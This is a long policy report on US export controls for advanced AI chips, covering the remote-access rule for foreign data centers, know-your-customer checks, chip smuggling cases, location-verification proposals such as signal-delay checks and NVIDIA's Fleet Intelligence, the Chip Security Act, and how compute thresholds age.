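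The rule adds up compute across "linked data centers." According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), these are sites whose physical or digital connections let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. An operator can't avoid the rule by dividing 1,000 H100s between two buildings that it runs as one system. BIS's 2024 proposal for cluster reports treated sites as connected only if the links carried more than 300 gigabits per second. The new rule could cover much slower digital links.

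How the rules apply is less clear when the customer connects the sites. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 690 H100s, or about 11 million aggregate TPP, from each of ten independent providers. It could use them to work on the same model with a method such as DiLoCo, which exchanges data only occasionally. If the sites worked together without losing speed, they would perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about 42 days at 16 bits. Sharing a model might make them linked data centers under the definition. But the license requirement depends on knowledge, and each provider might not know about the other nine.

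Operators also have to decide whether to add separate customers' computing power together. If three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s from the same data center, each has access to 4.7 million aggregate TPP, but together they have 14.2 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the rule doesn't clearly resolve this. Cautious operators will use the combined total, so each customer's effective limit falls as more Chinese companies use the site.

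Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the compute for customers from D:5 countries separate from the rest. This would make the count easier to defend but lose some of the efficiency that cloud providers gain by moving work to whichever machines are free.

### Checking the customer's customers

To show that it did not know of a restricted use, a chip seller must get information about the data center's know-your-customer (KYC) checks. The checks must establish whether people or companies from Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly own or control any of the data center's customers. BIS wants to stop companies from avoiding the rule through spinoffs and restructurings. If a data center refuses to provide the information or doesn't have it, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a restricted use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

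The ownership check is broader than the license requirement. A Singaporean cloud customer with a Chinese minority shareholder should show up in the check, even though its headquarters and ultimate parent are in Singapore. The seller then has to find out whether the shareholder controls the company. Holland & Knight reads the rule as requiring companies to consider control as well as ownership when identifying the ultimate parent.

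The checks may also have to cover the customers' own clients. BIS explains in the rule's introduction that compute counts if a customer from an unrestricted country uses it to train models for a Chinese company, helps train such models, or provides models to such a company. Suppose a Singaporean startup rents 1,000 B200s in Malaysia and trains a model for a Chinese carmaker. The chip seller then needs information about the carmaker from the data center, which has to get it from the startup. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not give data centers the right to ask for it.

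The threshold is also hard to apply to "providing" models. A developer might run its chatbot on 2,000 rented B200s and get 5 percent of its requests from Chinese companies. The whole installation has an aggregate TPP of 72 million, but 5 percent of that is 3.6 million, well below the threshold. It isn't clear which figure the data center should use, and the developer may not know where all its business customers are headquartered.

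Some operators will struggle even with the first level of checks, including the Malaysian ones that have promised their clients confidentiality or provide only the building and its power. Such an operator could once tell a chip seller that it didn't know who used the chips, but now that answer can stop the sale. This is probably the most effective part of the rule, because it gives data centers in any country a strong reason to collect the information if they want new chips.

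A KYC check relies on documents, so a front company with false ownership papers can still pass, as Huawei's probable use of Sophgo showed. The check also takes place mainly before the sale, and a customer's owners and clients may change later.

### When the use changes after the sale

BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a restricted one as a transfer within the country, even if nobody moves the chips. For example, a data center in Thailand might buy 2,000 H100s for Japanese customers and later rent 1,000 of them to a company from Shanghai. Those chips have an aggregate TPP of 15.8 million, so the operator needs a license before the new customer starts using them.

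This applies to chips already abroad before the rule, and to operators who had no part in importing them. For shipments without a license since November 19, the supplier must tell the recipient that switching to a restricted use later requires BIS's permission, according to The National Law Review. The recipient must also follow BIS's KYC guidance.

Data centers that were already providing a "significant volume" of compute to restricted companies have 90 days to get a license to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculates that the deadline is February 17, 2027, and stresses that operators must have the license by then, not just have applied for it. NVIDIA says licensing for the H200 took more than half a year. If BIS works at the same speed, many operators will have to suspend service to some customers or risk a violation.

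The rule doesn't define "significant volume" for this purpose, though BIS seems to mean the same 12 million aggregate TPP. BIS also warns that operators without a license will "face future export restrictions" but, as WilmerHale points out, doesn't clearly identify which prohibition they would be breaking. BIS might mean only that these operators won't get more chips, or it might consider the existing service itself a violation. Losing access to more chips would hurt an operator that plans to expand, but one that already has enough could ignore the threat.

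### The exception for recommender systems

A data center doesn't need a license to provide compute for "commercial recommender systems," programs that online shops and social networks use to rank or suggest products and content. BIS considers these less of a threat to national security. The systems must be designed and used only for this purpose, which excludes anything that generates new content. The exporter also has to report the arrangement to BIS.

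Recommender systems run on the same chips as language models. A Chinese social network could rank videos on 5,000 rented H100s during the day and train a chatbot on them at night. That would break the conditions of the exception, but neither the report to BIS nor the number of chips would reveal it. To detect it, the operator would have to examine the customer's workload, or at least notice when it changed.

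The law firms also describe the exception differently. Holland & Knight writes that it covers compute provided exclusively for recommender systems. WilmerHale writes that it applies when the data center provides computing power only for such a system. Suppose a site rents 20 million aggregate TPP to Chinese companies for recommendations and another 5 million for chatbots. If the operator can exclude the 20 million, the remaining 5 million is below the threshold. If the exception requires the whole arrangement to be for recommendations, the operator needs a license for all 25 million.

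### Data centers inside the United States

The new section applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. None of these has happened to a chip in a Virginia data center, so the National Law Review concludes that the rule doesn't cover compute rented from facilities inside the United States. A Chinese company could need a licensed provider to rent 800 H100s in Malaysia but not to rent 8,000 in Virginia.

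Renting chips is potentially the largest gap in the rule. CNAS used an estimate that the United States has 85 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity outside China. Hardware improvements didn't create the rental gap, and changing the threshold wouldn't close it.

There are reasons to treat American data centers differently. Their operators are under direct American jurisdiction, and moving their chips to China already requires an export license. The government could also act faster against a dangerous customer of a data center in Virginia than of one in Johor. But it would first have to learn of the customer, and the 2024 proposal to require American providers to identify their foreign customers was never adopted. The rules on weapons and military intelligence still apply to some services, and BIS's May 2025 statement referred to cloud providers "wherever located."

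### Whether BIS has the authority

WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority for every part of the rule. BIS's guidance used to exclude computing services, and BIS later supported a bill to give it power over remote access. This suggests that BIS didn't think it already had that power. But agencies also ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they have, so its support for the bill alone doesn't prove that existing law is insufficient.

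The legal basis is strongest for new sales. BIS has long restricted exports based on how the buyer will use an item, and a rule barring sellers from shipping chips to a data center for a particular use fits that model, since the license covers the chip, which crosses a border.

The part about existing chips is harder to justify. When an operator in Thailand replaces a Japanese customer with a Chinese one, the chips stay in the operator's racks. BIS can point to its regulations, which define a transfer within a country to include a change of end use. But if every new customer can count as a change of end use, BIS is in effect licensing the computing service, which its older guidance said it didn't do. An operator that challenged the rule in court would probably start with this argument.

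The Remote Access Security Act would settle most of this dispute and could let BIS license access directly, rather than depending on a transfer of hardware. Until then, companies have to comply with a rule that a court might later limit.

### The claim about older rentals

BIS also used the new rule to reinterpret its 2023 controls. It wrote that chips in a data center have always been "for an entity" from a D:5 country if that entity was the "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than 50 percent of the data center's total compute. BIS said companies that broke this requirement should report themselves.

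The older control is based on the share of a data center's compute that is used, with no minimum amount. If a Chinese company uses 60 of the 100 H100s at a small site, its aggregate TPP is less than a million, far below the new threshold of 12 million, but its share is 60 percent. At a site with 100,000 H100s, a Chinese company could use 40,000 and stay below half, though its aggregate TPP would be far above the new threshold. An operator therefore has to pass both tests, since a rental below the new threshold can still fail the older one.

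The National Law Review mocks the idea that the prohibition had always existed without companies knowing. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past rentals "significant but contestable." The phrase "for an entity" can be read BIS's way, since someone can buy a chip on behalf of a tenant. But if BIS had read it that way since 2023, it could have told exporters in its May 2025 statement on cloud providers, which instead warned about weapons and military intelligence. Companies that followed the older guidance have a good argument that they had no fair warning.

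The claim still leaves them to choose between reporting a violation that a court might not recognize and staying silent, which risks a larger penalty if BIS turns out to be right. Banks and investors that finance data centers face a related problem, because a facility's past rentals could now affect its ability to get new chips.

### Arguments for and against restricting rentals

Supporters of tighter rules argue that a chip's location makes no difference to what a customer can do with it. A model trained in Malaysia works just as well in China, and its weights can be sent there over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that it wanted to stop companies from using foreign data centers to get around existing restrictions. The House vote of 369 to 22 suggests that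 this position has broad support in both parties.

The strongest reason to prefer renting chips to selling them is that a provider can end a rental. If the United States learns that a customer works for the Chinese military, the provider can close its account the same day, but an H200 in Shenzhen has no remote off switch. Providers also keep records of how much compute each customer uses, and the revenue goes to companies outside China. These advantages depend on the provider knowing its customers and being willing to refuse them, which is also an argument for the KYC requirements.

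BIS's licensing policies partly reflect this difference. BIS has a presumption of denial for chips going to Chinese-owned data centers in third countries, but it reviews chips case by case if someone else owns the data center and rents the chips to a Chinese company. That review isn't limited to the H200 and its equivalents, so a Chinese company could in principle get permission to rent Rubins abroad, although it has no such route to buying them.

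The industry objects mainly to the cost and uncertainty. American chipmakers and their foreign customers had already protested against the Diffusion Rule. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects the new threshold to be "onerous" to apply, since operators must measure compute across all their customers and may have to renegotiate contracts. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) is more reassuring for data centers in allied countries, which can still buy American chips. Katten advises operators and lenders to check immediately who owns their customers.

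Restricting rentals could also hurt the United States commercially. If Chinese companies can't rent NVIDIA chips abroad, foreign data centers or Chinese cloud companies may buy Chinese chips to serve them. NVIDIA makes the same argument against export limits, but it is weaker for rentals as long as Chinese chipmakers can't meet demand at home. The separate license requirement for shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil adds to the pressure on data centers in those countries.

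In its announcement, BIS credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. Trump has also spoken about possibly restricting American companies that operate data centers abroad, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says it is unclear whether this will become policy.

The public can comment until January 19, 2027, four weeks before existing rentals need a license. Morrison Foerster recommends that companies address the threshold and the method of adding up compute. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), published on December 3, still gives the rule's original threshold of 12 million aggregate TPP.

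## Knowing where chips are after they are sold

An export license application names the buyer, destination and intended use, and BIS decides before the chips leave. Afterward, the buyer can resell the chips, move them to another country or add them to a larger cluster, and they will work just as well. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) noted that there was no way at the time to know a chip's location or owner after export. NVIDIA has since released software that can locate some of its chips, and Congress is close to requiring location checks.

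Resale makes chips harder to track. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how NVIDIA sells some chips directly to users and others through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, or through a few large distributors that supply many small resellers. NVIDIA and the server builders are responsible for what a reseller does only if they have "knowledge" that it intends to divert the chips. They can't protect themselves by avoiding information, because BIS expects them to investigate warning signs. Foreign resellers are also liable under American law, and BIS can fine them on its own authority. But the Justice Department needs an arrest and usually an extradition to put one on trial, and it often needs another government's help to see a foreign company's records.

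### What is known about diverted chips

The public figures on diversion measure different things, and none of the three in this table is an estimate of all the chips that have reached China illegally. The last column uses NVIDIA's reported asking price of $27,000 per H200 for Chinese companies.

| Amount | What it covers | Equivalent in H200s |
|---|---|---|
| $13.4 million | transactions that investigators traced, 2022 to 2025 | 500 |
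| more than $800 million | eight smuggling networks with over $100 million each | 30,000 |
| $4.6 billion | hardware purchases linked to one company, Megaspeed | 170,000 |

The first figure comes from the nonprofit C4ADS, which examined individual transactions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. It is a minimum because this method can only count deals that left a trace. The second comes from a statement by Senator Mike Rounds's office, which cited reports of at least eight networks, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The third, also from C4ADS, includes every purchase linked to Megaspeed, whether or not the hardware stayed where it was supposed to.

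Tom's Hardware also reports that authorities believe billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips have reached Chinese buyers through third parties. A billion dollars would buy about 37,000 H200s, or fewer if they were sold in complete servers. By comparison, BIS had approved almost 880,000 chips for China by May 2026.

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, is the best-known case. The United States and Singapore have investigated it for more than a year over suspected diversion, and it denies any wrongdoing. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and NVIDIA and says that some of the chips may have gone to China. Jensen Huang called NVIDIA's dealings with the company "completely normal" and said that NVIDIA had counted every GPU it deployed.

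In April, the owner of a Malaysian data center ended Megaspeed's contract and gave Megaspeed's 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another customer. At Colossus's power per chip, that would be enough for about 45,000 H100s. A tenant that owns its chips has to move them when it loses its space, but the original export license doesn't show where they went.

According to Avellar and Grunewald, a 2026 American indictment in the Super Micro case accuses three men affiliated with the company, including an executive and another senior employee, of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The indictment alleges that they used non-working replicas to deceive inspectors after the real servers had been shipped. Prosecutors still have to prove these accusations. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* describes charges from March 2026, apparently in the same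 case, over chips worth billions of dollars. It also mentions a November 2025 indictment of three Chinese nationals accused of smuggling through countries such as Thailand and Malaysia.

### Licenses for five countries

Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The requirement is part of the same rule as the limits on remote access, but it applies regardless of who will use the chips or how many there are. If a Malaysian company buys 100 B300s for its own research, the seller needs a license even though the chips' aggregate TPP is 5.4 million, less than half the threshold for rented compute. The requirement also covers transfers within each country, so the Malaysian company would need a license to resell the chips to another company in Malaysia.

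The Commerce Department chose these countries because it sees a "higher-than-normal" risk of diversion there. BIS reviews applications case by case. According to The National Law Review, it considers the effect on national security and foreign policy, how well the country's export controls work, and how closely the country cooperates with BIS on enforcement. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. This lets BIS respond if smugglers move to a new country, but only after someone notices the shift. The United Arab Emirates has a separate license requirement, with an exception for preapproved companies, according to Holland & Knight.

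The five-country license requirement doesn't apply if the final recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. An American cloud company can therefore send 10,000 B300s to its own data center in Johor without this license. It may still need a license under the remote-access rules if it rents the chips to Chinese companies.

To use this exclusion, the exporter must send BIS a report by the first business day of the following month. The report must include:

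- the companies involved in the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional end users
- the product's name, stock number and export control code
- its TPP, the quantity and the date of the transaction

The list doesn't include serial numbers. BIS can learn from these reports how many B300s arrived in Johor in December, but not which ones, or whether they are still there a year later. Only an honest owner would report a later sale, so BIS wouldn't learn about smuggled chips this way.

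The exclusion treats American ownership as a sign of low risk. That is reasonable for a large cloud company that American authorities can investigate at home. But the Super Micro indictment is about people at an American company, though one that was a seller rather than the final recipient.

The rule also pressures governments. According to The Vanguard USA, the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could restrict imports from them or add companies to the Entity List, which names foreign buyers that face special license requirements.

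### A registry and inspections

The least ambitious proposals require no changes to the chips. BIS would keep a registry of serial numbers and owners, update it when chips change hands, and send someone to check whether the chips are where they should be.

An inspector needs a reliable list to check against. BIS has license applications and export filings, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that these show how many chips a buyer has received over time, not how many are at a site now. Ordinary export rules don't require companies to keep inventory logs, though BIS did require logs and twice-yearly reports from foreign data centers it had approved in advance as Data Center Validated End Users. The November rule abolished that program, so BIS now collects less inventory information than it could have under the earlier framework.

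Avellar and Grunewald rate six ways of checking a chip's location:

| Method | Effectiveness | Maturity | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing shipping documents | low | relatively established | not invasive |
| On-site inspection | high | established | invasive |
| Inspection through fixed cameras | medium | relatively established | relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Video tour directed by an auditor | medium | relatively established | relatively invasive |
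| Random requests to return chips | high | new | relatively invasive |
| Signal delay | high | new | not invasive |

The "high" ratings for the last two are predictions, since no export control agency uses either method yet.

On-site inspections have the longest track record, but they take a lot of staff time. BIS is small, and Avellar and Grunewald argue that even the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for it for fiscal year 2027 wouldn't be enough. They propose that BIS accredit private auditors, which it doesn't do now. Matching serial numbers on labels isn't enough, as the alleged replicas in the Super Micro case show. An inspector should also check that a sample of the machines works, and ideally confirm the machines' identity using the secret keys stored in their chips.

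Video inspections are cheaper but easier to fake, especially now that AI can generate convincing live video of a data center. An auditor can make faking harder by asking for unexpected actions, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. Inspections of any kind also tend to cover only the places that a company has declared. In the 1980s, nuclear inspectors in Iraq concentrated on declared facilities and missed a secret weapons program.

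With random return requests, inspectors would not have to travel. BIS would pick serial numbers from the registry at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office, which would check them and send them back. Someone could fly a chip from China to Malaysia in that time, so the proposal would also require owners to use an established carrier such as FedEx, whose records show where the package started.

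A small sample is enough to expose a large diversion. If 10 percent of a buyer's chips are missing, a request for 30 chips has a 96 percent chance of including at least one of them. If 1 percent are missing, the chance is 26 percent, and BIS would have to request about 300 chips to raise it to 95 percent.

Avellar and Grunewald expect these requests to add little work for data centers, which already replace broken chips. In a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s, operators replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, an owner with 100,000 chips would replace 450 a year, and 30 requests would add 7 percent. An owner with 10,000 chips would replace only 45, so the same 30 requests would add two-thirds. BIS needs a sample of about the same size however many chips an owner has, so the requests add proportionally more work for smaller owners.

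The Senate has also passed a bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, that would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines that result from their reports of smuggling. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. An employee can reveal a site that no inspector would know to visit. The bill still needed House approval when Mangalorean reported on it.

### Location verification by signal delay

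A chip can also help prove its location. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number over the internet. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long the round trip takes. The signature shows which chip answered, and the delay sets a maximum on how far away it can be.

Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. The signal has to go out and back, so a chip that replies within t milliseconds can be at most about 150t kilometers away:

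maximum distance ≈ 150 km × delay in milliseconds

Suppose an owner says its chip is in Johor, just across the strait from a landmark in Singapore. If the reply takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 kilometers of the landmark. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers away, and a reply from there would take more than 17 milliseconds even at the speed of light, so the chip can't be in Shenzhen. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 4,500 kilometers away, so it could be in Johor or Shenzhen. The slow reply doesn't show that the owner lied, since the network may have been busy.

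Most sources of error make a chip look farther away than it is. Light in optical fiber travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, cables don't run in straight lines, and the routers and the chip itself need time to process the message. The formula still gives a true upper limit on the distance, but that limit may be too loose to be useful. Adding landmarks narrows the area, because the chip has to be inside the circle around each one. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes combining measurements in this way and suggests using satellite links, though someone would have to install antennas and pay for the service.

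BIS could estimate a chip's location more narrowly by assuming normal internet speeds instead of the speed of light, but that would make cheating possible. If traffic from Shenzhen to Singapore normally took 40 milliseconds, officials in Singapore might accept any reply under 30 as proof that a chip was not in Shenzhen. A direct private fiber line could return one in about 26. No cable could beat a 17-millisecond limit based on the speed of light, but more chips in permitted locations would fail the test unless there were landmarks near all the major data centers.

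The check depends on the chip's key staying secret. If someone copies the key, another computer close to the landmark can answer in the chip's place. An attacker who controls a landmark can also falsify the measurements. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that stronger physical protection for the key would make location checks much more trustworthy than today's chips allow.

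A chip also has to be installed and connected to respond, so the method can't locate chips in transit or in a warehouse, such as the 600,000 H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong.

Avellar and Grunewald report that a basic version has worked on H100s. They estimate that developing the firmware, the chip's built-in software, would cost less than $1 million, and that running the landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. NVIDIA could cover even the highest annual figure by selling fewer than 500 H200s.

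### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA introduced its own location software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. Customers install a program on their servers that sends data on the GPUs to a cloud service run by NVIDIA. Tom's Hardware reported that NVIDIA's tracking uses data from the GPUs and network delays to estimate where they are. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, explains that customers can inspect the software's code and that the software can't switch off a GPU or change how the GPU works. It was voluntary at launch, and Jacobs considered it unlikely to stop smuggling because operators could decline to use it.

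NVIDIA has since made it harder to decline. It first required Southeast Asian cloud companies to join if they wanted to become official partners, a status that gives them preferred access to its chips. On November 30, 2026, it extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the software covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, and NVIDIA will inspect customers' sites after delivery.

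That is a useful start, but 100,000 GPUs is less than a month and a half of current Rubin shipments. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that NVIDIA hasn't said when the requirement takes effect or exactly how it will check locations during audits. NVIDIA hasn't disclosed any penalties either. Public evidence so far shows that customers are installing the software, but not that it has caught anyone trying to deceive it.

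### Hardware that reports or limits its own use

A location check can show that a chip is in Johor, but not whether a Chinese company is training a model on it. One way to find out is to audit the cloud provider's records of how much compute each customer received. Avellar and Grunewald call this a new method of medium effectiveness. It depends on the provider keeping honest records, so some researchers want the chips to report their own use.

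*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes adding a protected processor to each AI device, in a tamper-resistant casing. The processor could sign a record of the device's activity that the owner couldn't alter. For example, it might confirm that a cluster had performed fewer than 10²⁵ operations on a model, without revealing the model or the training data. A stricter version could block computation past a limit or connections to more than a certain number of other chips.

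The advantage over an inspection is that the rule would stay with the chip wherever it went. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that if this hardware were secure enough, regulators could enforce the rules remotely and would no longer need to know a chip's location. But because the hardware would enforce limits itself, a flaw in it could stop a customer's legitimate work, which is more serious than the wrong report that a faulty location check produces.

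Some of the necessary technology already exists. Many processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that keeps data secret from the machine's owner and can sign statements about what is running. Fleet Intelligence can use cryptographic signatures to confirm that Blackwell and Rubin chips are genuine and their configuration is unaltered. But the owner of a genuine chip with the correct software can still use it to train any model. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* listed the remaining research questions in 2024, including whether protected areas can reliably verify the data a chip processes, and whether the checks can run across a large cluster without slowing it too much. The 2025 proposals are designs for future hardware, and NVIDIA's current product doesn't do what they describe.

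### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require the Secretary of Commerce to make location verification a condition for exporting advanced AI chips. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the bill would require methods that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment but doesn't prescribe a technology, so measuring signal delay would be one option. Chipmakers would also have to report credible information about diversion, and the Commerce Department would have to study further safeguards.

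The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026, and the Senate included it in its version of the annual defense bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing unnamed sources, reports that Senate Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott agreed on December 3 to include the bill in the final version, the last of the lawmakers involved to do so. For the bill to become law, Congress still has to pass the defense bill, as it has every year for half a century, and the president has to sign it.

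Eastland describes the requirement as "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" that can prevent diversion. If the final text offers that choice, the requirement's effect will depend heavily on how the Commerce Department writes the regulations. A strict rule might require a signed reply from each chip, while a lenient one might accept an inventory produced by the owner's software, which would be much less reliable if the owner is smuggling chips.

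### Chips already in use

New security features can take years to reach customers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2025 that delay-based tracking would take two to four years. Avellar and Grunewald say it could be ready in about one year, because they expect chipmakers to deliver it as a firmware update. But the 2025 study warns that the H100's protection against reinstalling old firmware is probably not secure enough. If owners can go back to a version without the location check, only new chips will solve the problem.

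If Congress requires a feature that needs new hardware, and the feature takes two to four years to arrive, NVIDIA will ship another 1.7 million to 3.5 million GPUs without it in the meantime, at the current rate of 72,000 Rubins a month. Those would add to all the Blackwells and the 4.3 million Hopper chips that Epoch AI estimates NVIDIA had sold by the end of 2025.

The share of compute without the feature would fall quickly. If total compute tripled every year, the rate CNAS assumed for the United States, the older chips would make up a third of it one year after the feature arrived and a ninth after two years. But the older chips would still be as fast as before. Matching the peak speed that Colossus had in March 2025 would take 50,000 Rubins, less than 3 percent of those 1.7 million. Smugglers would also have good reason to look for older chips, because the new ones would be easier to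 trace.

Software updates can cover part of the gap. Fleet Intelligence runs on Hopper chips, but its cryptographic check works only on Blackwell and Rubin, according to TecnoAndroid. NVIDIA therefore has weaker evidence that data from an H200, which is a Hopper chip, comes from the chip the customer names. The experiment with H100s suggests that Hopper hardware can support a signed location check, so the limit may be in Fleet Intelligence rather than the chips.

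An update also needs the owner's cooperation, and someone who has bought smuggled chips won't install it. NVIDIA and BIS could still learn from chips that don't respond, but only if they know which ones should. If a registry shows that a Thai company owns 2,000 H200s and only 1,400 respond, an inspector has a reason to visit. Without a registry, nobody would notice that 600 were missing. A registry is therefore the most urgent of the proposals for existing chips, as well as the simplest, and it doesn't depend on new hardware.

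The Chip Security Act applies to chips when they are exported, so it doesn't appear to cover those already abroad. Under the November rule, an operator may still need a license before it starts using those chips for Chinese customers, but BIS may not know when that happens.

### Objections to tracking

An industry group that includes NVIDIA argued that chip tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible. NVIDIA weakened this argument when it made its Fleet Intelligence software mandatory for its foreign neocloud customers. But the software has mainly been used by customers who chose to install it, and it hasn't been publicly tested against a determined smuggler. The objection therefore still has some force against a law that relied only on location checks.

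Security researchers have documented many of the weaknesses, from stolen keys to manipulated networks. Avellar and Grunewald reply that a check can be useful even if someone can evade it, as long as it makes evasion more expensive. They recommend measuring signal delay continuously as a first check, using video to confirm the results and sending inspectors to suspicious cases, so that a smuggler would have to deceive several independent systems. Their argument is convincing for small smuggling networks that need to keep costs down, but less so for a government that wants 50,000 chips badly enough to pay for private fiber lines and laboratories that can extract keys.

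Customers have reason to worry about privacy. Fleet Intelligence collects data on how heavily GPUs are used, how much power they draw and how data moves between them, which could reveal a good deal about a company's business. Enforcing export controls requires much less data. A chip could prove that it is in a permitted area without giving an address, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that it could deliberately delay its replies to the landmark so that their timing would not reveal a more precise location.

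A related fear is that chips could have a kill switch. If NVIDIA could turn off chips remotely, anyone who broke into its systems could too, and foreign buyers would depend on the US government's goodwill to keep their data centers running. NVIDIA left this ability out of its software partly to address these concerns. That makes tracking easier to accept, but it also means when NVIDIA finds a chip in the wrong country, it can only tell the authorities.

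China's government has said that the spying allegations around NVIDIA are unfounded and meant to smear Beijing. Chinese buyers also have a practical reason to object to tracking, because the data would go to an American company that answers to the American government. Washington could reply that a location check is a fair condition of selling licensed chips for use in China. Beijing already limits imports of the H200, and could just as easily treat the check as a reason to refuse the chips.

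Who does the checking also matters. NVIDIA knows its products best, but it earns money from the customers it would be investigating. Huang's assurance that the company had counted all of Megaspeed's GPUs didn't satisfy investigators in either country. If BIS or an accredited auditor could see the location data directly and choose which sites to inspect, the result wouldn't depend on the seller's word.

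## Fixed thresholds, moving thresholds and how rules are updated

Most of the limits in BIS's rules are absolute numbers, such as a TPP of 4,800 for a chip or 12 million aggregate TPP for rented compute. The laws on AI models also use absolute numbers, 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. Critics are often right that such numbers go out of date as the technology improves, but it depends on what the number is for.

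### Why a fixed number might age

The argument has four steps:

1. The number stands in for something harder to measure, such as a model's capabilities or a country's lead in AI.
2. The relation between the two changes as hardware and methods improve.
3. Officials change rules more slowly than companies change the technology.
4. The rule therefore becomes less accurate every year until someone amends it.

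The European threshold for AI models has stayed the same while training runs have grown. When EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, the largest known training run was Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, five times the threshold of 10²⁵. Fourteen months later, xAI released Grok-3, which Epoch AI estimates took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The threshold was then about 2 percent of the largest run.

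Whether this is a fault depends on what the threshold stands for. Under the AI Act, it is a sign of "high-impact capabilities," which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That standard rises as the most advanced models improve, so a fixed number can't keep matching it. The Act's drafters anticipated this. According to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission must amend the threshold when necessary for it to "reflect the state of the art."

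Other dangers are absolute. A model that can help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen can still do so after ten better models have come out. A regulator who worries about this should keep the threshold at that level of capability, however far the frontier moves. But a fixed number of FLOP doesn't track that level either, because better algorithms reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute needed halved every year, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall to about 1.3 × 10²⁴ within three years. Erben and colleagues add that there may also be reason to raise the threshold, because society may adapt to a dangerous capability, for example by using other AI models for defense, so that it is no longer dangerous.

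The disagreement over export control thresholds is mostly about their aim. In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had previously followed a "sliding scale," trying to stay a couple of generations ahead, but now had to keep as large a lead as possible. A fixed limit on chips serves the newer aim without amendment because the gap between the permitted chips and the best ones widens with every generation. People who want American companies to keep selling older chips see that widening gap as proof that the limit is outdated.

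The effects of a fixed chip limit change over time, though. A developer with permitted chips can train a better model each year as algorithms improve, even as it falls further behind developers with the newest hardware.

### How fast officials can act

The third step is weaker than it looks, at least in the United States. BIS issued at least six major rules on chips and memory between October 2022 and November 2026, and interim final rules let it set a limit within days. In April 2025, the government began requiring a license for H20 exports without amending the thresholds. NVIDIA released four new generations or versions of its main chip over the same years, so BIS did not act more slowly than the hardware changed. It still left the 4,800 threshold unchanged, which looks more like a choice than a delay.

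Quick updates make planning harder for companies, which can adapt more easily to a strict threshold than to one that may change overnight. NVIDIA designed the H20 to published thresholds, then took a $4.5 billion charge when the government changed its mind. AI developers face the same problem, because a training run takes two to six months and a new threshold could apply to a run that has already started. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators publish a non-binding range in which they expect future thresholds to fall, so that developers can plan for them.

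### Catching too much and catching too little

An outdated threshold can cover models that no longer matter, miss models that do, or do both. Meta's Llama 3.1, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is above the European threshold although it is far from today's frontier. A newer model that learned from a stronger one might be more capable than Llama 3.1 but fall below the threshold because it needed only 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. No single compute threshold can exclude the first model and include the second, because the weaker one used more compute. The Commission would miss more models like the second if it raised the threshold, and cover more like the first if it lowered it.

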